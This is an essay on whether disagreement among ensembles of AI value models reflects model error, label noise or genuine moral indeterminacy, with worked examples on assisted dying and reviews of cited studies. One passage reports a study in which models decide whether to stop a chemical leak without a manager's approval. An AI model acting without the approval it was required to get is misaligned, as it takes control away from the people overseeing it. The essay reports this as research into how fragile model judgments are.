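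| Dataset | Variance and model errors | Separate output and annotator disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.287 | 0.785 |
| Hate speech | 0.267 | 0.445 |
| Emotions | 0.071 | 0.198 |

On the restaurant reviews, removing the separate output reduced the correlation with annotator disagreement from 0.785 to 0.356, but hardly changed the correlation between variance and errors. Using 15 components instead of 3 raised the correlation between variance and errors from 0.189 to 0.312, while the correlation with annotator disagreement stayed near 0.78. This is good evidence that the two estimates measured different things.

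The evidence is weaker for the other datasets, especially the one about emotions. The strong result for restaurant reviews also depends on a particular kind of disagreement, measured by how often annotators answered "unknown" when asked about a feature. About three quarters of the noise-level labels were "unknown". Many reviews presumably don't mention noise, so the model may have learned to detect missing information, which is easier than predicting a conflict of values.

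In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods to outline structures such as lung nodules in medical images. Four or five specialists had outlined each image independently. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should be better at identifying unfamiliar images, and aleatoric uncertainty should be better at showing where the specialists disagreed. This held for most methods and tasks. Ensembles of models trained separately from different random starting points did best overall.

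The separation was still incomplete. For every method with an epistemic component, the average epistemic value was less than a fifth of the average aleatoric value. For methods other than ensembles, success at identifying unfamiliar images also depended on the choice of aleatoric method, which shouldn't matter if the two kinds of uncertainty are separate. In their paper on structural limits, Christensen and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Kahl and colleagues in which methods that separated the two in simulated data didn't consistently do so in real data.

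Kirchhof and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept that the distinction is useful during training, particularly for choosing which cases to label next. They ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by each term and what they want to use it for.

These successes depend on having something to check each estimate against. Researchers can compare the epistemic estimate with the model's errors, and the aleatoric estimate with the answers of several annotators. A builder of value models could do the same with datasets that keep every annotator's label, to learn whether a model is bad at predicting people's answers or people really do disagree. The builder couldn't train a third output to detect indeterminacy this way, because the training data would have to include verdicts from several admissible idealizations.

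### Disagreement that data can't reduce

More data is supposed to reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. "More data" can mean more examples of the same kind or new kinds of information about each example. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) proposes that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty and new kinds of information reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a patient's medical record may leave the diagnosis uncertain no matter how many similar records a model has studied, but a blood test may settle it.

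The same can happen with moral judgments. If 60 percent of annotators firmly approve of assisted dying and 40 percent firmly object, a model that sees only descriptions of the two societies can't do better than 0.6. If we also tell the model who is answering, it may be able to predict every answer, so uncertainty that was irreducible without that information can become reducible.

Neither kind of data would remove moral indeterminacy, because the admissible idealizations already include all the relevant information. More data would only make each model better at representing its own idealization. Suppose five partly trained models predict 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and more data moves their predictions to 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mutual information, which is the part of the uncertainty that data should reduce, rises from 0.268 to 0.971 bits because the models have learned more.

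We could call this disagreement aleatoric if the word simply means "irreducible". Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineering researchers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only express which uncertainties a modeler intends to reduce. On that view, a builder could call indeterminacy aleatoric to say that she has stopped looking for an answer, but it would still be wrong to infer that the disagreement is noise.

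Averaging many noisy answers from one person usually brings us closer to her considered judgment. An idealization's verdict, however, needn't involve any error, and it doesn't vary at random when we consult the same idealization again. If five idealizations give the verdicts 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 0.6, but this number doesn't approximate any underlying verdict.

The 0.6 isn't a stable frequency either. If we ask enough people about assisted dying, the share who approve will settle near some value. The share of idealizations that approve depends on which ones the builder includes and how she counts them. If she adds a near-copy of the first model, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.667 and the total entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.918 bits, although nothing relevant to the moral question has changed. To compute an entropy, we have to give each idealization a weight, and its being admissible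 doesn't determine that weight. A supervaluationist doesn't need weights, because she considers only which claims are true on every standard, and adding a copy of a standard can't change that.

Irreducible disagreement doesn't prove that a question is indeterminate, either. If epistemicists are right, the disagreement reflects ignorance that no amount of data would reduce.

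## Can an ensemble be built so that its disagreement marks indeterminacy?

Standard uncertainty measures use only an ensemble's predictions, so they don't show why the models differ. A builder could instead control why they differ by including only models that each apply a permissible standard correctly. Any disagreement would then come from differences between the standards. Wang takes this approach in a proposal for AI agents, where a conflict between reward models with slightly different weights marks a hard choice.

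### Incommensurability and small improvements

In Wang's main example of a choice between incommensurable options, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him.

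To show that such options aren't simply equal, philosophers use the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's choice between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
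3. The improved legal career still isn't better than the musical one.

The two original careers aren't equally good either, because if they were, anything better than one would be better than the other, which contradicts the third step.

### Several permissible rankings

Wang's design follows the account of incommensurability in Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). On this account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. When two things differ in several respects, those respects usually have a range of admissible weights, and each set of weights produces a permissible ranking. One option is better if every permissible ranking puts it higher, and the two are equal if every ranking ties them. If the rankings disagree, we may prefer either option, and the two are incommensurable.

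Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the rankings to members of a jury, and a person torn between options to someone with conflicting jurors in her head. Wang's reward models correspond to the jurors.

On this account, incommensurability comes in degrees. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable in genius, while Einstein clearly outranks Salieri, and other composers fall between these cases. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" if nearly all permissible rankings favor it. They also let some rankings count for more than others, with weights that obey the rules of probability. But a ranking's weight represents how much consideration it deserves, not how likely it is to be correct. If rankings with 80 percent of the weight favor one society over another, that doesn't mean there is an 80 percent chance that it is better.

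### A worked example

Let $A$ be the society that allows assisted dying and $B$ the earlier society. $A$ scores 8 for patients' control over their treatment and 4 for protection from pressure, while $B$ scores 5 and 7. If a model gives control the weight $w$ and protection the weight $1-w$, then $A$'s lead is

$$[8w+4(1-w)]-[5w+7(1-w)] = 6w-3.$$

Suppose every weight on control from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, and the builder includes five models spread across that range. The table gives $A$'s lead over $B$ as it stands and after two improvements.

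| Weight on control | $A$ scores 8 and 4 | $A$ scores 8.2 and 4.2 | $A$ scores 9 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The models split over the original societies and still split when $A$ improves by 0.2 on both values, as the small-improvement argument requires. They all favor $A$ when it improves by 1 on both values, and any improvement above 0.6 would be enough. A single model with a weight of 0.5 would score the original societies equally, at 6 each, and would rank $A$ higher after even the slightest improvement.

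Because the lead rises steadily with the weight, a builder needs only the models at the ends of the range, 0.4 and 0.6. If those two agree, so does every model between them. Random draws could miss the ends. If five weights were drawn uniformly at random from the range, there would be about a 13 percent chance that all five models favored the slightly improved $A$, even though some permissible weights don't favor it.

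### The same split from ignorance

Wang considers whether an agent could recognize hard choices by the entropy of its predicted choices, but rejects the idea because entropy can also be high when the agent is uncertain or the options are equal. His ensemble doesn't distinguish hard choices from uncertainty, but it does distinguish them from equality, because models with different weights won't all rate two options as equal when they trade control against protection.

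A second builder might believe that exactly one weight is correct but know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If she builds models with the same five weights, she gets the same table. Her ensemble also passes the small-improvement test, because raising $A$'s scores by 0.2 still leaves her unsure whether the correct weight favors $A$. We therefore can't tell from the models' scores whether the original split is incommensurability, as the first builder says, or ignorance, as the second says.

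Wang comes closest to this problem when he compares his ensemble with robust optimization, a family of methods for making decisions when some quantities are uncertain. He says robust optimization considers a continuous range of weights, whereas his ensemble contains separate models with precise weights. This makes no difference in the example, because the result depends only on the ends of the range. He also says robust optimization assumes that a correct set of weights exists, while his ensemble assumes that none does. This is a real difference in what the builders believe, but the ensemble can't show which belief is true.

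The builder therefore needs an independent argument that every weight in the range is permissible. Wang says it would be wrong to insist on weighting efficiency and fairness exactly 50:50. He also imagines all ethics experts agreeing, with certainty, that no single set of weights is correct. This imagined case shows that his view is coherent, but not that the experts would be right.

The case of Sartre's student doesn't settle the matter either. An epistemicist can accept that the student would still be torn if he knew every consequence of his choice, and say that this is because he doesn't know how much each consequence matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply to the small-improvement argument, that the two careers may be comparable even if we can't tell how they compare. Wang disagrees with epistemicism, which he calls a minority position, but doesn't argue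 against it.

There is also a third way to interpret the weights. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a supervaluationist could use their model and treat each ranking as an acceptable way to make "better" precise. They prefer their own interpretation because of their view that "better" means "what we ought to prefer", but say they can't conclusively decide between the two. The interpretations give different answers when the models split:

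| What the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 represent | Is it true that $A$ is better than $B$? |
|---|---|
| Permissible ways to weigh the values | No |
| Acceptable ways to make "better" precise | Neither true nor false |
| Candidates for the one correct weight | Either yes or no, but we don't know which |

So even if we knew that every weight was permissible, a split might not be a case of moral indeterminacy. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, it is a fact that assisted dying didn't make the society better, didn't make it worse, and didn't leave it equally good.

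### Why near-unanimity isn't enough

Hájek and Rabinowicz's account shows why it would be risky to relax the rule and count a change as progress if four of the five models approve. They developed it in response to Derek Parfit's argument about a series of populations, each much larger than the last but with slightly worse lives. Each population seems better than the one before, yet the series ends with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit found it repugnant to conclude that this last population is better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some of the steps are only almost improvements, and that a series of these can end in something worse.

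Suppose a society relaxes its assisted-dying law in five steps, each giving patients more control but weakening the safeguards. Each of five models has a threshold below which the safeguards are too weak, and no gain in control can make up for crossing it. If each model's threshold is crossed at a different step, then at every step four of the five models rank the new version of the law above the previous one. But by the end the law has crossed all five thresholds, so every model ranks the final law below the original.

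This can't happen with the fixed weights in the worked example, because the model with the middle weight is on the winning side of every four–one vote, and its ranking is consistent. It can happen if the models use thresholds, as moral views often do.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the account a step forward but argue that it avoids Parfit's repugnant conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Their objection concerns population ethics rather than Wang's use of the account.

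### Who sets the range?

The slightly improved $A$ ties with $B$ at a weight of about 0.467. If the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, the two societies are incommensurable. If they run only from 0.47 to 0.53, $A$ is better. Whether the change was progress therefore depends on the range, and Wang doesn't explain how to find that range.

Engineering practice offers little guidance. Wang notes that engineers choose a self-driving car's weights by trying them in test scenarios and looking for ranges that make the car reliable. Nobody claims that those weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk. He also describes a 2020 study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance that organs traveled, and identified the rules that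 couldn't do better on one measure without doing worse on another. Choosing among those rules still depends on how much regional fairness is worth in lives.

The builder could try to learn the range from people's choices, but Wang points out that the data look the same whether a person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she came to prefer it. In the worked example, someone who finds the societies incommensurable might choose at random between $B$ and $A$, whether $A$ is the original or the slightly improved version. A Bradley–Terry model could fit her choices well while replacing her range with a single weight of about 0.483. It would predict that she chooses the original $A$ 47.5 percent of the time and the improved $A$ 52.5 percent of the time, and it would take over a thousand answers to tell those rates reliably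 from 50 percent.

Surveys could include "incommensurable" as an answer, separate from "equal" and "unsure". Wang doubts that most respondents could tell the three apart, and thinks that a small group of experts able to do so would lack democratic legitimacy.

Language models may not be reliable judges of this either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to distinguish preference problems that have a determinate answer from those that don't. In the problems without one, some preferences are missing or standard rules for group choice give no solution, so the result is only indirect evidence about moral weights.

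### Members that make mistakes

Even with the correct range, the builder still has to make models that apply it. Wang's design assumes that the models differ only in their weights, but learned models also make errors, and their effect on the result depends on how the builder makes the models.

A separate model could be trained for each weight, but each would then make its own errors. When $A$ scores 9 and 5, all five models should rank $A$ higher. If the model with a weight of 0.4 underestimates $A$'s lead by 0.5, it will estimate that lead as −0.1 and disagree with the other models. The user would then wrongly conclude that the societies are incommensurable.

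Another option is to train one model to score control and another to score protection, then combine their scores using the five weights. All five members then share the errors of these two models. Suppose the control model overrates the original $A$ by 2 points. This raises $A$'s lead in each member by twice that member's weight on control. The leads then run from 0.2 to 1.8, so the ensemble unanimously favors $A$ even though the societies are incommensurable. An error in the other direction could split members that should agree.

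Benavoli and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should represent its uncertainty about what a person wants and, separately, allow her preferences to be incomplete, so that she has no preference between some pairs of options. To do both, an ensemble would need a range of plausible leads for each permissible weight, with the range of leads representing possible error and the range of weights representing the permissible standards. If each member gives only one number, the ensemble's disagreement mixes possible error with differences between permissible standards.

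### Deliberation instead of measurement

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that formal methods alone can't resolve vagueness about what an AI system should do. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn something it needs in order to act optimally, from normative indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists for what it should do. They link three philosophical views of vagueness to the feedback that developers tend to seek:

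- Epistemicism goes with preference learning. If a correct set of values exists, developers can try to infer it from people's choices.
- The view that some values are truly incomparable goes with refusal, such as rejecting facial recognition altogether.
- The view that vagueness comes from language goes with efforts to define fairness and secure equitable outcomes.

Dobbe and colleagues consider each response incomplete. They want developers to deliberate with the people a system affects, and to treat dissent as a sign that the system's design may need to change.

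An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) discusses a dispute over Amazon's facial recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of the US Congress with arrest photographs. Forty percent of the members it wrongly matched were people of color, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a high-risk task. A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, so choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, like choosing the weight on control. Better measurements of accuracy wouldn't show which trade-off is acceptable, or whether the police should use the software at all.

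Epistemicism is less closely tied to preference learning than Dobbe and colleagues suggest. An epistemicist can hold that nobody will ever discover the correct weight, and a person's choices may not reveal it even if it exists. Dobbe and colleagues' "normative indeterminacy" is also broader than moral indeterminacy, since people can lack an agreed standard even when one standard is correct.

Deliberation could give the range of weights some legitimacy, but it might not show that every weight in it is permissible. Suppose one group is convinced the correct weight on control is 0.4, another is convinced it is 0.6, and they compromise on the range between them. The ensemble's splits would then reflect the groups' unresolved dispute, and neither group thinks the societies are incommensurable.

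In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) agrees with Wang that there are no correct weights to discover, relying on Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. He also objects that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem, because a system that has to act must eventually apply an implicit weight, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. This objection matters less when a system judges past moral changes, because it can leave two societies unranked.

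Berlin's claim is harder to reconcile with the members of the ensemble. Each of the five models adds control and protection on one scale, so each assumes the common measure that Berlin denied. If he was right, the mistake may be using any weight at all, rather than insisting on a single one. Hájek and Rabinowicz mention, but set aside, an extreme case in which no ranking of two things is permissible. An ensemble whose members rank everything can't represent that case.

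Still, people who deny that there are correct weights confidently rank some very different things. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Such cases suggest that some trade-offs are impermissible, but the limits they set are too loose to justify a range as narrow as 0.4 to 0.6.

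## What checks could separate the three readings?

The models' predictions alone can't show why the models disagree, so the builder has to change something and see whether the disagreement changes too. The table lists six ways to do this and the result to expect under each reading, using a split over assisted dying as the example.

| Check | Model uncertainty | Label noise | Moral indeterminacy |
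|---|---|---|---|
| Add data or model capacity | Models converge | Models converge as errors average out | Each model becomes surer of its own verdict |
| Ask the same people again | Answers hold | Answers change, and often change back | Considered answers hold |
| Give labelers facts and time | Labels hold | Labels become more consistent | Disagreement survives |
| Reword the case | Some models' verdicts change | Some labelers' answers change | Every model's verdict holds |
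| Retrain with new seeds, same idealization | Verdicts change | Verdicts hold unless the labels are new too | Verdicts hold |
| Change the idealization, same training | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Verdicts change |

A disagreement that persists after more data, new seeds and rewording, but changes with the idealization, would best fit moral indeterminacy. But each check can mislead, and some of the predictions are hard to tell apart in practice.

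### Adding data or capacity

More labels help only if they cover cases that distinguish the models' values. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of patients' control and protection, the models could continue to disagree, and the disagreement could be mistaken for moral indeterminacy. Agreement can also mislead, because the models may only have converged on the judgments of one group of labelers.

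Larger models may not agree more. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models of different sizes gave to one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. Relative to Gemma, Llama favored "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. These were language models rather than reward models, but developers build reward models from them. If a developer switches to larger models and the disagreement grows, the increase might therefore reflect the influence of the base models.

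### Asking the same people again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

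A third round with 241 of the participants helped to show whether these changes lasted. Someone whose answer merely fluctuated is more likely to switch back than someone who has changed her mind for good. Participants who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of a reversal between the second and third. Those who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most of the changes therefore don't look like considered revisions, although people may not always know why their answers changed.

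If independent slips caused all of the 14 percent, each answer would be wrong about 7.6 percent of the time. The majority of five answers from the same person would be wrong only about 0.4 percent of the time, so repeating the question would be an easy way to remove most of these errors.

The kidney studies suggest that slips aren't the main cause of inconsistent answers. In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 52 people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time in three easy cases, but only 86 to 88 percent in three controversial ones. People clicking the wrong button would have done so in the easy cases too. Haste doesn't explain the difference either, because unusual answers to the controversial cases took longer on average. People were least stable when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

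This last result fits two explanations. A person might slightly prefer one patient but judge with some random error, or she might find the patients incommensurable and choose arbitrarily each time. Retesting can identify careless labelers, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Consistent answers are also ambiguous. Keswani and colleagues found that participants who answered repeated cases more consistently came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and started using a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, aren't enough to tell which happened, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

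### Giving labelers facts and time

If a disagreement about assisted dying rests on a false belief about the law's safeguards, accurate information should reduce the disagreement. In the earlier study by Shafiei and colleagues, agreement rose only slightly after annotators read about one bad consequence of each option, but that was very little information.

The choice of facts in a briefing can change labelers' answers. A briefing that contains only true stories about pressured patients might lead most labelers to oppose the law, and one about painful deaths might lead most to support it. Agreement after either briefing would be weak evidence that full information settles the question. A long briefing could also tire people, so a builder might give a comparison group an equally long text on an unrelated topic.

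It is unclear how much extra time helps. In the kidney studies, longer deliberation was associated with less stable answers, but participants set their own pace and probably slowed down because the case was hard. In the retest study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 46.5 percent of participants said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between sessions, but only 16.2 percent said that this had changed their mind about any of them. Two weeks of occasional thought is far less than idealization requires, so these figures are weak evidence of what sustained reflection would do.

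### Rewording the case

A value model's verdict on assisted dying should be the same whether the description is formal or chatty. If the verdict changes when only the wording does, the model isn't applying any moral standard reliably, so its disagreement with other models is poor evidence of moral indeterminacy.

Language models often fail this check. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had one language model rewrite the posts and four others, from 2024 and early 2025, judge who was at fault. They also varied how they asked for the verdict on 100 of the original posts.

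| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing one sentence | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as friends' opinions | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice instead of a set list of verdicts | 55.0% |

When the models judged the same unchanged post three times, they gave at least two different verdicts in 8.3 percent of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of the small edits as noise. This comparison may slightly overstate the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new verdict has to differ from the usual one. The effect of changing the point of view is clearly larger than the noise. The 55 percent figure is harder to interpret, because another model had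 to turn the free-form advice into verdicts and may have misclassified some of it.

Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, in 54 percent of cases after a rewrite, while verdicts against the other person changed in only 8.9 percent. So models, like people, seem least stable on close cases. Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts overall.

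Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness and ran each version 100 times. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone moved the rate of taking the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario at one level of seriousness. The largest shift was 99 points. With 100 runs, a rate has a standard error of at most 5 points, so chance can't explain shifts this large.

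Irrelevant material can also affect a model's verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and images with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant content, such as a description of a bad smell. Putting an unpleasant text before a clear-cut moral choice lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 points on average. Neutral and pleasant texts lowered it too, so part of the drop came from adding any text at all. The effects on GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, were often not statistically significant.

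A model can pass the check because it fails to respond to changes that matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but four older models rated the two campaigns about equally. A builder should therefore also vary the moral content and see whether the verdict changes. Libert and colleagues did this by raising the stakes. In 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario, the rates either moved fairly consistently in one direction or stayed about the same.

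When a company runs the model, answers to an unchanged question can shift because the company has updated the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) documents a model whose behavior changed under the same name. A builder who compared verdicts from different months could mistake such an update for sensitivity to wording.

People's moral judgments also depend on how a question is presented, and value models learn from those judgments. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants, which showed that people's ranking of two actions can reverse when the question is asked in a different but equivalent way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers have to show the same person both versions to measure how often individuals are inconsistent. The 132-person survey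 in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave each participant only one of four versions of each scenario, so it can show how context shifts a group's answers but not how many individuals would contradict themselves.

### Several idealizations, several seeds each

The builder learns most by combining two checks, retraining with new seeds and changing the idealization. Suppose she approximates three idealizations by randomly assigning labelers to three procedures. One group studies the medical evidence (Facts), another argues with people who disagree (Debate), and the third spends time with dying patients and their carers (Visits). Each group then labels the same comparisons. For each procedure, she trains several models that differ only in their seeds. Statisticians call this design nested because each model belongs to only one procedure.

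Let $\mu_k$ be the average lead that the models for procedure $k$ give the later society, $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of those leads, and $\mu$ the average over all $K$ procedures. If every procedure has the same number of models, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}_{\text{within procedures}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)^2}_{\text{between procedures}}.$$

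The table compares two ensembles that look almost the same until we separate these parts. The last row assumes that the leads within a procedure follow a normal distribution.

| | Diverging ensemble | Scattered ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead: Facts, Debate, Visits | +1.0, +0.8, −0.9 | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 |
| Standard deviation within each procedure | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Overall mean lead | +0.3 | +0.3 |
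| Variance within procedures | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Variance between procedures | 0.73 | 0 |
| Overall standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Models that rank the later society lower | 33% | 36% |

For the diverging ensemble, the variance between procedures is $(0.7^2+0.5^2+1.2^2)/3$, or about 0.73, almost 99 percent of the total. Retraining a Visits model with a new seed would almost certainly give another negative lead. In the scattered ensemble, the procedure makes no difference, and a new seed could easily reverse any model's verdict. Averaging the models within each procedure would leave the diverging ensemble split but bring every average in the scattered one close to +0.3.

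The builder can only estimate the true means from a limited number of seeds. With five seeds per procedure, each estimated mean in the scattered ensemble would have a standard error of about 0.38. She might well observe means of +0.7, +0.3 and −0.1 and think that the procedures diverge.

She can correct for this by subtracting the variance that seeds alone would produce. The three observed means have a sample variance of 0.16, and the seeds account for about $0.74/5 = 0.148$, which leaves only about 0.012. Libert and colleagues make a similar correction when they measure the effect of paraphrasing.

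New seeds don't reveal label noise, because all the models for a procedure learn from the same labels. If the Visits group happened to include more opponents of assisted dying, every Visits model would reflect that, and the difference would count as variance between procedures. The builder could split each group of labelers in half and train separate models on each half's labels. If the two Visits halves disagreed as much as Visits and Facts did, the difference between Visits and Facts could be due to who was in each group.

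### How the result can mislead

Shared pretraining can hide differences between groups of labelers. Suppose every model starts from a base model that favors individual freedom, and each group supplies only a few thousand comparisons, far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to substantially weaken a base model's influence. The Visits models might then keep that preference and approve of assisted dying, even though most of their labelers didn't.

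Shared pretraining can also make the variance within procedures too small, because it makes the models similar. Gleave and Irving suspect that this similarity is a tradeoff for needing fewer labels.

A persistent bias can instead look like divergence. If the builder used Llama for the Facts and Debate models and Gemma for the Visits models, the difference in base models alone could produce a gap between procedures, and the gap would persist with new seeds. Christian and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ten reward models in which the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked words.

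Training with more seeds can't remove such a bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which averaging reduces, from the effect of fixed choices such as the model, which researchers can reduce only by varying those choices. The builder should therefore use several base models and train each one for every procedure.

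Varying the base model wouldn't remove a bias caused by the procedure. If the Debate group rated one society at a time while the other groups compared two, the kind of reversal that Landy and colleagues found could make its labels differ from theirs. Using the same question format for every group avoids that problem, but other side effects, such as fatigue after a long debate, are harder to rule out.

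Even perfect measurements would show only that the procedures diverge, not that they are admissible. Suppose the builder replaced the visits with a film full of lies about the law, and the resulting models had an average lead of −0.9. The variance between procedures would be just as large, but nobody should conclude from it that the morality of assisted dying is indeterminate. The builder has to argue separately that each procedure improves people's values. Even if she succeeds, an epistemicist can still hold that one of the procedures gives the correct verdict.

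### Which checks have researchers run?

Researchers have retested people on moral questions and fitted simple value models to each session, as in the kidney studies. Christian and colleagues varied the amount of training data for reward models and measured the effect on value-laden words, but not on judgments about societies. The rewording experiments tested language models' verdicts, not reward models' scores, and the scores might be more or less stable than the verdicts.

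The seed experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues covered summaries and assistant replies, not moral change. Shafiei and colleagues gave annotators more information, but no published study appears to have trained value models on moral labels from before and after annotators receive more information. No one appears to have changed the idealization while keeping the training fixed, or to have run the nested design on a moral question.

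## What does a unanimous verdict of moral progress certify under each reading?

If all five models had ranked the society with assisted dying above the earlier one, the change would have passed the unanimity test, a result we can call a certificate. If the models are fallible estimates of one unknown verdict, the certificate is evidence, strong or weak, that this verdict favors the change. If they are moral standards, the certificate is closer to a proof, but only if the ensemble includes every admissible standard.

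| Reading | All members approve | The members split |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Evidence of progress, which is stronger the more independent the members' errors are | There is a correct verdict, and some members have missed it |
| Label noise | Evidence of what most labelers think when they don't slip | Slips misled some members |
| Moral indeterminacy | Determinate progress, if the ensemble covers every admissible idealization | No determinate verdict, if the members on both sides represent admissible idealizations correctly |

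### Under model uncertainty: several estimates of one verdict

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that applies to any group of fallible judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. Each member has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is more than one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of each other. Among groups of odd size, the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes settles near $p$. If each model is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

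The theorem is about majorities, but the same assumptions show how much a unanimous vote is worth. Suppose $h$ models approve and $k$ disapprove. If the change was progress, the probability of those votes is $p^h(1-p)^k$, and if it wasn't, the probability is $(1-p)^h p^k$. So if we began by thinking the two equally likely, the odds of progress after the vote are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}.$$

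The formula goes back to Condorcet, and *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) examines its implications. The odds depend on the members' accuracy and the margin $h-k$, but not on the size of the group or the proportion who approve.

| Vote | Probability of progress if $p = 0.9$ | Probability of progress if $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.998% | 88% |
| 4–1 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 90% | 60% |

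A 3–2 vote is exactly as strong as evidence as the approval of a single model, because the two dissents cancel two of the approvals. A 52–48 vote, with a margin of four, is stronger evidence than a 4–1 vote, with a margin of three. This sounds odd partly because anyone who saw a 52–48 vote would stop believing that each model was right 90 percent of the time.

The 99.998 percent in the table corresponds to odds of 59,049 to 1, which are not credible because real models don't err independently. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List raise a similar objection to Condorcet's assumption that jurors err independently. Jurors in a courtroom all respond to the same evidence, so if it is misleading, it misleads them all. Value models trained on the same labels have the same problem, and they may also share a base model and a bias toward long or modern-sounding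 descriptions.

Two studies of language models acting as judges suggest how much shared errors matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* estimates that ten judges amounted to only 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)*, nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. The judges in these studies weren't comparing societies, so the figures may not apply to verdicts of moral progress.

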